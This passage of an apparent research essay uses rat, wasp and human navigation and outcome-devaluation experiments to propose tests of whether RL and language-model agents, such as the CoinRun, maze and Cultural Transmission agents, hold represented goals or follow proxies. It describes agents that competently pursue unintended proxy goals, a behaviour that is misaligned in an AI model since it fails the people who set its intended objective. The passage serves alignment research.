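In one respect such a test would be cleaner on a network than on a goose. A feedforward network computes its next action from the new screen, so a slow reaction cannot explain why it runs on, and a maze game without momentum removes the other excuse. But Langosco and colleagues' agent would be a poor subject, because without memory it can neither complete a triggered movement nor keep track of a key that it no longer sees. If it walked on to the place where the key had been, it would have to be following something else on the screen, such as the shape of the corridor. Experimenters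 should therefore use an agent with memory, and hide keys as well as remove them. The explanations then predict the following:

| What happens to the key | Triggered response | Guided response | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears in full view | The agent goes on to the empty place | The agent loses direction or turns to another visible key | The agent gives up that route and heads for another key |
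| A patch covers it, but it is still there | The agent goes on to the place | The agent loses direction or turns to another visible key | The agent goes on to the place |
| A patch covers it, and it disappears underneath | The agent goes on to the place | The agent loses direction or turns to another visible key | The agent goes on to the place, finds nothing and looks elsewhere |

In training, a key vanishes from the maze only when the agent picks it up, so if the experimenter suddenly removes one, the agent may treat the disappearance as a success and move on. The experimenter can check this by also adding a key to the inventory display in half of the trials. If the agent represents having keys as its goal, the added key should change its behavior when keys are scarce, because without it the agent is still one key short. Deleting a piece of wall that the agent doesn't need would show how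 much any sudden change disturbs it.

Whoever runs this experiment should test many agents with different random seeds and report what each one did, as Brockmann did for her wasps. Otherwise, readers could easily treat a single agent that walks to an empty corner and stays there as typical, as they did with the wasp that made forty visits.

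## Moving the target and changing the route

A rat that always finds food by turning right may have learned to turn right, or it may have learned where the food is. Watching the rat can't show which it learned as long as it starts from the same place. An experimenter can find out by moving the food, changing the starting point, or closing the usual route, so that the old movement no longer leads to the food. The CoinRun agent's training left the same ambiguity, because the agent always started at the left of the level and found the coin at the right.

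### A turn or a place

In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns in a maze. Clark Hull and his followers thought it learns to connect stimuli with responses, such as a junction with a right turn. Edward Tolman thought it learns the layout of its surroundings and expects food at a certain place.

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how Tolman and two colleagues tested this in a cross-shaped maze in 1946. The rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group, the food stayed in the same arm, so the correct turn depended on the starting arm. For the other group, the food changed arms with the start, so the same turn always led to it. All the rats in the first group learned to make ten correct choices in a row. According to Whyte, only three of the eight rats in the second group managed this within 72 trials.

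This shows which task was easier, but not what a rat learns when either solution would work. To find out, Blodgett and McCutchan always started their rats from the same arm and left the food in the same place. The only landmark was a reflective disc just outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, most of the rats still made their usual turn. Goodman points out that following the disc would not have shown that a rat knew where the food was, since it could have learned just to run towards the disc. Later experimenters therefore put many objects around the maze and, for the test, started the rat from the opposite arm. A rat that repeats its usual turn then ends up in the wrong arm, because it has to turn the other way to return to the old place.

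*Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* also covers a 1996 experiment in which Packard and McGaugh used this test. After a week of training, most untreated rats went to the old place, but after another week, most repeated the turn. Before each test, the experimenters injected some of the rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic, to switch off one part of the brain temporarily. In the first test, rats with the hippocampus switched off no longer preferred the old place, and in the second, rats with the caudate nucleus switched off went to the old place again. So the rats that had come to rely on a turn still remembered where the food was. They had learned both solutions, and the amount of practice influenced which one controlled their behaviour.

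Other experimenters found that stress and bare surroundings also make rats more likely to repeat a turn, while a room full of landmarks makes them more likely to return to a place. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats don't naturally learn one way or the other, but use whatever relevant cues they have. Tolman thought that too many repetitions of one path give an animal only a narrow "strip-map", which is no use from a new starting point. CoinRun training was repetitive in one similar respect, since the agent always had to travel in the same direction even though the obstacles varied from level to level.

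### The wasp and the pine cones

Tinbergen moved the landmarks around a target but left the target in place. Female *Philanthus* wasps, which hunt honey bees, dig their nests near one another and have to find their own after every hunt. Gadagkar (2018), in *How to Design Experiments in Animal Behaviour*, describes how Tinbergen laid a ring of about 20 pine cones around a nest in the morning. In the afternoon, while the wasp was out hunting, he moved the ring to surround a sham nest he had made in the sand about 30 centimetres away. Whenever the returning wasp had clearly chosen a nest, he shooed her away before she landed, so that she had to choose again.

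He tested 17 wasps this way, and they chose the sham nest in all 105 trials. After he put the cones back around the real nest, they chose the real nest in all 86 trials. To check that the wasps were not following the smell of the cones, he cut off the antennae of four that had already learned the arrangement. They still followed the cones every time.

The wasp's homing is flexible, since she returns from wherever the hunt has taken her. But moving a few cones sends her past her own nest to a dent in the sand. This would happen if she steered by the ring of cones and needed no record of the nest. But a wasp that represented the nest's location might use the cones to work out where she was. She would then go to the same wrong spot, with the right goal but a false belief about her position. The experiment shows that the wasp relies on the cones, but it does not decide between these explanations.

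The wasp also had ways of finding the nest other than the cones. Tinbergen trained some wasps for two or three days with plates scented with pine oil and no cones. When he moved the scented plates to the sham nest, the wasps still went to the real one in 21 of 24 trials, so they must have been using something other than the plates. He also found that displaced cones misled wasps only within an area one to two metres across, and he did not know how the wasps got that close. *Insect navigation en route to the goal* describes bees, ants and wasps as using familiar landmarks in several distinct ways over a long journey. A wasp might therefore get home by a series of guided responses, each bringing her within range of the next cue.

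### A shortcut that others could not repeat

A stricter test is to block the route an animal knows and see whether it takes a direct path it has never used. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) proposed defining an expectation by this test. On their definition, a hungry rat expects food at a place if, when its trained path is blocked, it takes another that points straight there.

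Their rats learned to cross a round table, go through an alley, turn left and then right twice, and run down a final path to the food. A lamp just behind the food was the only light in the room. After each rat had completed the route five times, the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Of the 53 rats included in the results, 19 took the path that ended within a few inches of where the food had been. If they had chosen at random among the 12 longest paths, about four would have done so. Only 9% took one of the two paths closest to the blocked alley.

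Tolman and colleagues rejected the obvious objection that the rats were running towards the lamp. They argued that many rats should then also have taken the paths on either side of the most popular one, from which the light looked almost the same, but only five did.

But this reply is also a problem for their own explanation. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) reports that Gentry, Brown and Kaplan argued in 1947 that, because the paths were only ten degrees apart and looked alike, a rat with a map should also have treated the neighbouring paths as nearly right. When Gentry and colleagues repeated the experiment, no rats took the shortcut, and 37.5% took one of the two paths nearest the alley. Tolman and colleagues had suggested that more training would help, but when Gentry's team gave some rats nine more runs, still none took the shortcut. Birch and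 Korn also failed to reproduce the result in 1958. After 20 extra runs, their rats followed the light more, and when the light was on the opposite side, all their final choices were on that side too.

In 2018 Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual version of the maze. With a light at the goal, 20% chose the shortcut, more than chose any other path. With even lighting, only 5% did, and 35% took one of the two paths nearest the old route. People can certainly represent places, so failing this test doesn't show that someone can't. But the difference between the two conditions shows that a single light at the goal can easily produce what looks like knowledge of a place.

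Other animals provide better evidence. Kim cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home by straight routes that were new to them, although he notes that they may have used an unidentified landmark. An experimenter testing whether an artificial agent knows where a target is should likewise make sure that nothing visible at the target can guide it there.

### CoinRun with the coin elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, in which touching the coin ended the episode. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

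An agent that ignored the coin would still sometimes touch it by accident. To estimate how often, the researchers measured how frequently an agent would have run into an invisible coin. Agents that could see the coin missed it less often than this baseline implies, even if they had only seen it at the end of a level in training. So the coin had some influence on them, though usually not enough to stop them from running past it.

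Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further. An agent that gets nothing instead of 10 points in 2% of levels loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. This small difference can be enough because it consistently favors going for the coin, which earns the same reward as running to the end in the other 98% of levels. The improvement does not show that the agents came to represent the coin as a goal, since the coin may just have become one of the cues that steer them.

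### The passable wall and the critic

Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable to find out whether the agent was moving to that wall or just moving right. An agent trying to get to the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. If these runs are representative and independent, we can be 95% confident that the agent would do anything else less than 3% of the time.

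This shows that the agent isn't trying to stay at the wall and doesn't need to see the wall ahead to keep going right. The agent could still have a represented goal of getting as far right as possible, because an agent with that goal would also go through.

The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, responded differently from the actor, which chooses the moves. The two share visual layers, and during training the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to work out which of the actor's moves turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the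 actor continued through it.

They conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so that the actor's goal was "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic's estimates don't affect the agent's moves after training, so this mismatch doesn't show that the agent wanted one thing and did another. The estimates are also forecasts of reward, which need not be desires. In training, an agent next to the end wall was about to get the coin, so a high estimate there was correct.

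The size of the rise in the critic's estimates is also consistent with a forecast of reward. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a coin 35 steps away is still worth about 97% of one within reach, so most of the increase towards the end of a level probably reflects the falling risk that the agent will die or get stuck before reaching the coin. Someone who took the critic's estimates as a record of the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but it did not stop there in any of the 114 cases.

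### What a detour would add

A fairly simple policy can account for most of this behaviour. The agent moves right by default, and the position of any obstacle or enemy ahead determines when and how it jumps. An agent following this policy could handle new levels, because it would react to whatever is on the screen. It would also run past coins and through passable walls, and it wouldn't need to represent the coin, the wall or the end of the level. If a nearby coin sometimes alters its movements as well, that explains its slight tendency to collect coins. This policy is enough to explain how the agent can move so competently and still end up in the wrong place. In the terms used here, it is a guided response with a constant heading.

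The results don't prove that the agent works this way. They resemble results from a rat that has never had to start from the opposite arm. Langosco and colleagues showed that the agent wasn't mainly following the coin by moving it, but they left the start and the general direction of the route unchanged. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* mentions in a footnote that "always travel to the right" and "go to the end" could lead to different behaviour if the agent didn't start at the left edge, or if the level didn't end on the right.

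A detour would test more than a new starting point would. Suppose the agent runs right until it comes to a barrier it cannot jump over. The only way past is along an upper platform, which it can reach only from far back to the left. An agent that moves right by default will push against the barrier until time runs out, and so will one that steers towards an end wall it can see on the other side. An agent that represents the right-hand end as the place to reach, and can work out a route, should go back to the left, climb up and cross over.

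The existing CoinRun agent could fail this test just because it has no memory. Once the barrier has disappeared from the screen, the agent may be unable to tell that it is on a detour, and it would turn right again. A fair test would need either an agent with memory or a screen that shows the whole route. The agent would also need practice at running left, because otherwise a failure might only mean that it lacks the skill.

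With practice, the agent might learn to turn back whenever it meets a high barrier. Like the extra clauses in the earlier grid example, this rule could produce the right detour without any goal. The experimenter should therefore also include barriers that look the same but have a way up on the near side, so that turning back is sometimes a mistake. The end wall should be out of sight when the agent has to choose, to avoid the problem with Tolman's lamp.

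Langosco and colleagues report no test of this kind on CoinRun. Agents in mazes, including those the same team trained to find cheese, do make detours, but they can usually see the whole maze.

### Levels that separate the goal from the proxy

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) moved targets more systematically to find training methods that prevent the failure. Their main example is a mouse in a maze of 13 × 13 squares, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The true goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the true goal. For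 example, if the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse can reach the corner and stay there without ever getting the cheese.

From this we can work out how rare the distinguishing levels have to be before ordinary training may go wrong. Suppose that the return on every level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with this policy, though this doesn't show that it will.

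Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train for low regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy that has the least regret when an adversary chooses the levels to make its regret as large as possible. A mouse that ignored the cheese would do badly here, because the adversary could keep choosing mazes with the cheese far from the corner. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. A search that comes within ε of the minimum therefore leaves at most ε of regret on any mixture of levels, including those the agent meets after training.

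The guarantee depends on an adversary that can find the worst levels. In practice, the researchers used two methods that store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored levels. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

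With ordinary training, the mouse did not learn to go for the cheese reliably until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. The regret-based methods all succeeded at 1%. In a second maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, ordinary training needed only about 1%. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. CoinRun may be easier because many misplaced coins lie close to the agent's usual path, whereas the cheese can be in any direction from the mouse.

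Estimating regret was the main practical difficulty. The usual estimate compares the agent's current return on a level with its best past return there, which is misleading if the agent has never done well on that level. In a third environment, a version of Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best return for every level, it worked in all three environments, even with 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create some.

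A low return on distinguishing levels might just mean that the agent is lost. To check, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the trained agents by the proxy, which they had never rewarded. The mouse got 1 point the first time it reached the corner, or for collecting the dish. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy reward is harder to define, they measured the average number of keys the agent was carrying. These scores rose where the true returns fell, and the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. So the agents failed competently, as goal misgeneralization requires. But the proxy score depends only on where the mouse goes. A mouse that moves up and left by default, and sidesteps walls, would often score as well as one that represents the corner as its destination.

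In another test, they kept the walls and the starting square fixed and moved only the cheese, which gave 122 versions of the same maze. With better training methods or more distinguishing levels, the mouse found the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents still had "blind spots" where they did poorly. An agent that represented reaching the cheese as its goal, and could find its way around, should not have failed when the cheese was in particular squares, because the whole maze was in view. The blind spots suggest that the cheese and the corner both attracted the mouse, and that the cheese's position determined which attraction was stronger. They could also mean that the agent had too little practice with cheese in those squares to recognize it reliably. The heatmaps show only one trained agent for each method and mixture, so the exact pattern could be due to chance in training.

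Mazes like these could also provide a detour test without any new training. Suppose the mouse starts r rows below the top-left corner and c columns to the right of it, and the shortest route to the corner takes d steps. Each step down or to the right must be offset by an extra step up or to the left, so the route contains (d − r − c)/2 steps that lead away from the corner. An experimenter could take an agent that has learned to go to the corner and sort its test levels by this number. If the mouse is following a constant heading, it should reach the corner less often as the number rises. If it can work out routes to a represented place, the number should make little difference among levels whose shortest routes are equally long.

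## Changing what the outcome is worth

A rat that finds a new route to food may know where the food is, but this does not show that it goes there because it wants the food. An experimenter can test this by making the food worthless to the rat while keeping the route and the food's location the same. The rat should then stop going there if it went for the food, but continue if it has only learned to respond to its surroundings. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, tests for the desire that Heyes and Dickinson say a goal requires.

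### Pellets that make a rat ill

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes the classic version. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters let them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. A control group also became ill, but at times unconnected with the pellets. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the rats averse to the pellets pressed less than the control group.

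These rats had never felt ill after pressing the lever, so to press less, they had to combine the knowledge that pressing produced pellets with the knowledge that pellets were now unpleasant.

The test shows this only because pressing produced nothing. Suppose a rat doesn't know what the lever produces and only keeps a running value for pressing, which starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards the value of whatever follows each press. If the experimenter delivered pellets during the test, and a pellet counted as −1 for a rat that disliked them and 1 for a control rat, the first rat's value would fall to about −0.30 after ten presses while the control rat's stayed at 1. The groups would differ even though neither rat knew beforehand that pressing produced pellets. If nothing arrives, the value falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, in both groups, so any difference between them must come from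 what the rats knew before the test.

However, making a rat ill may not be enough to change what it wants. Dickinson and Balleine found in the early 1990s that after sucrose was paired with illness once, rats pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test. They concluded that a rat has to learn from experience that it no longer likes the food. Robert Rescorla then found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again.

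To try to explain the disagreement, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose as the reward, they made half the rats ill immediately and the other half ill six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. Both groups had worked at almost the same rate during that session. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the final action less than the others did, but not the earlier action. A second experiment showed that tasting the sucrose again reduced the earlier action too.

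They think that Pavlovian conditioning influences the action closest to the reward, and that only the earlier action depends on how much the rat has learned to value the outcome. If so, an experimenter who measures only the last few steps towards a target could mistake a weakened reaction to a cue for a change of goal. It would be better to measure an earlier choice, made while the target is still out of sight.

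A rat may also press less just because something about the situation has changed. Niv, Dayan and Joel (2014), in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, trained 13 hungry rats at length to press for a sugar solution, then tested seven of them thirsty instead of hungry. The thirsty rats pressed less, even though the solution is good for a thirsty rat too and both groups drank similar amounts in a separate test. Hunger had been part of the situation in which they learned to press, so changing it probably weakened the response. Telling a language model that an outcome has lost its value also changes the situation, so the experiment needs a control in which the model is told that something irrelevant has lost its value.

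### How practice produces habits

Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in rats that had earned 500, even though they no longer wanted the pellets. Psychologists call such an action a habit because a cue sets it off whatever its outcome is now worth. A habit in this sense can be either a triggered or a guided response, because the test does not show whether anything corrects the movement once it has started.

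The effect of practice has turned out to be less regular than this. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice pressed less for a devalued reward only if their training had been short. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for devalued alcohol after at least 100 sessions, although some became less sensitive to devaluation over time. Niv and colleagues point out that rats trained on two actions with different outcomes resist forming habits. People may resist them too, since de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining and failed each time.

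A conspicuous cue that always means "press now" may also make a habit form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage to start each trial. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within six.

So we can't conclude that artificial agents act from habit just because they get a huge amount of practice. An agent may instead be insensitive to devaluation because the outcome's worth never varied in training. The coin was worth 10 points in every CoinRun training level, so a network with a separate record of the coin's worth would have scored no better than one with the right moves built in.

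### Removing the link between the act and the outcome

Devaluation tests the desire for an outcome. A companion test, contingency degradation, tests the belief that the action produces it. The food stays as attractive as ever, but the experimenter begins to deliver it when the rat has not pressed. The strength of the link is often written as

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise. If the experimenter also delivers food in 5% of the seconds in which it does not press, ΔP falls from 0.05 to 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that understands this should stop.

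The result is harder to interpret than that of a devaluation test because the rat keeps getting food and can learn from it. A rat that only kept running values for pressing and not pressing would also eventually press less, as the two values became equal. Free food may also keep the rat at the food tray, where it can't press. The experimenter can control for this by giving a control group a different kind of free food.

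### Model-based and model-free learning

Many researchers identify goal-directed action with model-based reinforcement learning, and habits with model-free learning. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the difference in terms of what an agent stores. A model-based agent stores T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′), the reward there. It calculates the value of an action when it needs it:

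Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

where γ is the discount on later rewards. A model-free agent stores only the values, and corrects them after each experience by a fraction η of the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R(s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* turns the rat experiment into a task for such agents. Pressing the lever and then entering the food tray earns a reward of 1 before devaluation and −1 after it. With γ = 0.9, both kinds of agent initially value pressing at 0.9. Once the model-based agent has learned that the food is now worth −1, it calculates that pressing is worth −0.9 and has no reason to press. The model-free agent's stored value for pressing stays at 0.9 until the agent goes through the sequence again.

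But an agent can pass the devaluation test without planning. Between the two extremes is the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each later state s̃ when it starts from s, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ_s̃ M(s, s̃) R(s̃)

where M(s, s̃) is the expected number of discounted visits. In the lever task, M for eating is 0.9, so changing R from 1 to −1 immediately changes the value from 0.9 to −0.9, without any search through possible actions. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, explain that such an agent adapts quickly when rewards change but slowly when actions begin to lead somewhere else, because the old consequences are built into M. To detect planning, an experimenter would have to change what the actions lead to as well.

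An agent can have a represented goal, as defined here, without planning. An agent with a successor representation has one because it stores the worth of an outcome separately from information about how to reach it, then combines the two. Passing the devaluation test is therefore good evidence for a represented goal but much weaker evidence for mesa-optimization.

The other half of the mapping is also doubtful. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) mention an account in which repetition itself strengthens a habit. A model-free value, by contrast, records how much reward an action has earned.

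An agent can also fail a devaluation test although it represents a goal. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, describe an agent that simulates a person's daily life, with a language model that evaluates actions by their predicted outcomes and a memory of habits that the researchers put in by hand. It chooses the action with the highest total

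U = w_G Q̄ + w_H H

where Q̄ is how well the action serves the current goal, from 0 to 1, and H is the strength of the habit. The weights add up to 1, and w_G falls when the simulated person is stressed, tired or distracted. Suppose a devalued action has Q̄ = 0 and H = 0.8, and a sensible alternative has Q̄ = 0.6 and H = 0. If w_G is 0.7 when the agent is calm, the habit scores 0.24 and the alternative 0.42, so the agent stops doing the worthless thing. If stress halves w_G to 0.35, the habit scores 0.52 and the alternative 0.21, so it carries on. The agent represents a goal in both cases. A single devaluation test shows what controls the behaviour at that moment, and an agent that fails it may still have a goal that would guide it under other conditions.

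### Which outcome to devalue

Suppose an experimenter makes the coin in CoinRun worthless and the agent still runs to the right. This is what one would expect if it responds to cues, but also if its represented goal is to reach the right-hand end, because the coin was never what it was after. The experimenter has to devalue the proxy. If the agent can find out about the change, the explanations predict:

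| What controls the agent | The coin becomes worthless | The right-hand end becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to cues | It runs right | It runs right |
| A represented goal of reaching the end | It runs right | It stops running right |
| A represented goal of getting the coin | It stops seeking the coin | It still seeks the coin |

The original CoinRun agent cannot detect a change in what the outcome is worth. Its weights θ are fixed after training, and the probability of each move, π_θ(a | o), depends only on those weights and the current screen o. Changing the reward changes neither, so the agent will behave exactly as before, even if it has an accurate internal record of its goal. The critic's forecasts would not change either.

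Devaluation tests can also be hard to interpret when the agent does observe rewards. Devaluation works on rats because illness changes how much they like the food. An agent might represent the right-hand end as its goal but have no mechanism by which experience could make it care less about getting there. It would then keep going there despite any number of penalties, as a person might who wanted something for its own sake. Stopping after a well-controlled devaluation is therefore good evidence for a represented goal, but continuing is only weak evidence against one.

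### Giving the agent a way to find out

One solution is to give the agent a memory and include its last reward in its input. The agent could then learn during an episode that an outcome has become bad, without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and got the same failure. But the agent would first have to learn in training that outcomes can change in value. The experimenter could teach it this with other objects, for example by sometimes making apples or gems harmful halfway through an episode, and then devalue the proxy only in the test.

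Another solution is to retrain the network in a separate phase. The experimenter could place a CoinRun agent next to the end wall in small rooms, penalize it for being there, then freeze the weights and return it to the start of full levels. If it no longer sets off to the right, the retraining has changed its behavior in a part of the route where it was never penalized.

This resembles the rat experiment, but gradient training may change much more than the value of the wall. If the agent learns to step left in the small rooms, it may step left everywhere. It would be better to penalize the agent whatever it does there, and to retrain a second copy in the same way in rooms from the middle of a level. If both copies stop running right, the retraining has disrupted the behaviour in general. The algorithm must not replay stored experience from the original levels, because ordinary model-free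 updates could then carry the wall's lower value back along the route step by step.

Retraining may also devalue the outcome only partly. Brown and Young report that old values held back new ones in their agents, and they relate this to gradient starvation, in which a network's dominant features prevent it from learning about others. If an agent recognizes the end of a level mainly by one feature, retraining may devalue mostly that feature, and others may still attract the agent.

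An agent that keeps learning during the test will eventually change its behavior, whatever its internal workings. Shah and colleagues continuously trained an agent in a grid where chopping a tree earned a point and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the last few standing. Because its training never stopped, we can't tell from this recovery whether it ever understood that chopping had become a bad idea.

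### The agent that sees its penalties

Shah and colleagues' Cultural Transmission agent, which followed an "anti-expert" to coloured spheres in the wrong order, already has a reward input and a memory. In training, its partner always knew the right order but sometimes disappeared during the episode, and the agent learned to follow the partner and then continue in the same order from memory. It earned reward only for visiting the correct spheres, not for following. An extra training objective taught the network to predict the partner's position.

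The partner stayed for the whole test. Shah and colleagues placed the agent in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres and averaged its score over 100 random seeds for each type of partner. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far below the 0 or 1 that a random or idle agent usually gets.

Of the changes made in the rat experiments, this is closest to changing what an action leads to. A correct sphere was still worth as much as before, but following the partner no longer led to it. An agent that wanted to visit the correct spheres, and could learn from its penalties that the partner was wrong, should have stopped following the partner.

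The agent's persistence counts against that explanation, but it fits both following as a response and following as a goal. If the partner is a cue that steers the agent, the cue was still there. If the agent represents staying with the partner as a goal, it was still achieving that goal, and the penalties were for something else. The agent could even have had the intended goal and a fixed belief that partners know the way, because no partner in training had ever been wrong.

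The agent's internal prediction of its partner's position doesn't help distinguish a guided response from a goal, because both could use it. The agent's behaviour after a partner disappears in training is more informative. It can't be steering by a partner it no longer sees, and an agent that only wanted company would presumably look for the partner. Shah and colleagues therefore describe the unintended goal as imitating the demonstration. To test this, the experimenters could remove the anti-expert halfway through. If the agent completed the wrong order from memory while collecting penalties, it would be reproducing a route, though perhaps still without representing that as a goal.

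A proper devaluation would have to make the partner itself unwelcome. The experimenter could keep the agent in a small pen without spheres, have the partner walk up to it repeatedly, and penalize the agent each time the partner comes close. The agent would never be penalized for following, just as the rats never became ill from pressing. A control agent would receive the same number of penalties while the partner was far away. Both agents would then enter a world with spheres and a partner, with the reward input held at zero. This would happen in the same episode so that they keep their memory of the penalties.

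If the first agent followed its partner less than the control did, the partner's new worth would have affected an action that had never been punished. But the agent might only have learned to back away from a partner that comes close, so the experimenters should check whether it still sets out towards a partner that has gone behind a wall. If both agents followed as before, the experimenters would have to check that penalties can affect this network at all, for example by testing whether the agent uses them to work out the order of the spheres when alone.

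The agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners as a remedy, and this could well make it more selective. But it would not show which explanation was right, because an agent could learn to follow a partner only while its rewards are positive, using the last reward as another cue.

### Devaluation in language models

With a language model, the experimenter can state that an outcome has lost its value. This is quick and doesn't change the weights, but the model may treat the statement as an instruction to stop. It would be better to give the model a fact that implies the loss of value. If an agent has learned to collect blue tokens for one shop and red tokens for another, the experimenter could mention that the first shop has closed, and see whether the agent collects fewer blue tokens but as many red ones. A general disruption would affect both. However, rats resist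 forming habits when they are trained on two actions with two different outcomes, so this test may fail to produce the habitual behaviour it is meant to detect.

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed a more complete experiment to find out whether an agent could model compulsive behaviour in people, about which there are two competing theories. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned which responses to give as well as healthy people did. But when the experimenters told participants that some outcomes had lost their value, the patients were more likely to keep working for them. Their habits may have been too strong. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so they may have known too little to use this information.

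In the proposed experiment, two identical copies of an agent learn to respond to cues for rewards, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worth nothing, and test both copies without feedback. They also test whether each copy still knows which response earns which outcome. If habit causes the agent to keep responding, only the copy with long training should do so, and its knowledge should be intact. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should keep responding, and their knowledge should be poor.

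Schulz and Scheuber argue that the agent's behaviour alone "constrains little". Devaluation tasks are simple, so an agent can solve them in many ways. A language model's training data also includes texts about habits, so the model may produce the expected pattern by imitating the people in those texts. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand. If those models predict it, the result can't show whether the agent has a habit or is imitating one.

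The proposed experiment would silence the pathway inside the network that leads directly from the cue to the response, then repeat the test. If a habit was overriding the agent's knowledge, the agent should now stop responding for the worthless outcome. If its goal-directed control was weak, silencing the pathway should not help. The input is the same with and without silencing, so what the model has read about habits cannot explain a difference in its responses.

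This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but the intervention works only if researchers can separate the agent's habits from its goal-directed control, and a network may not have separate parts for each. The argument is weaker for agents never trained on text, such as a maze agent, because they could not have read how rats behave in a devaluation test, though they could still pass one in an unexpected way.

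As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have taken a deep reinforcement learning agent or a language-model agent through all the steps of a devaluation test. The closest is probably *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), which replaces the task in the agent's instructions, rather than changing the value of an outcome, and measures how far the agent persists with the action that suited the old task. It tests a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in three text environments that involve household chores, science experiments and online shopping.

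Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more persistent in all three. It also reduced the network's attention to the words describing the task and increased its attention to the current observation. When training also included contrasts between tasks, the model persisted less, and its success rate in unfamiliar situations was 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points higher.

The rise in persistence resembles the rats whose pressing became insensitive to devaluation after long training, and the shift in attention fits an agent that relies more on what is in front of it. But an agent that ignores a new task might be pursuing the old one as a goal, so the result is weaker evidence for cues than it seems. A devaluation version would keep the task description and add a fact that makes one outcome pointless, such as that the person who wanted a clean mug has left the house. Running it on copies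 of the agent saved at different stages of training would show whether longer training makes the agent less sensitive to such facts, as Adams found in rats.

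## Changing the network's internal record of its target

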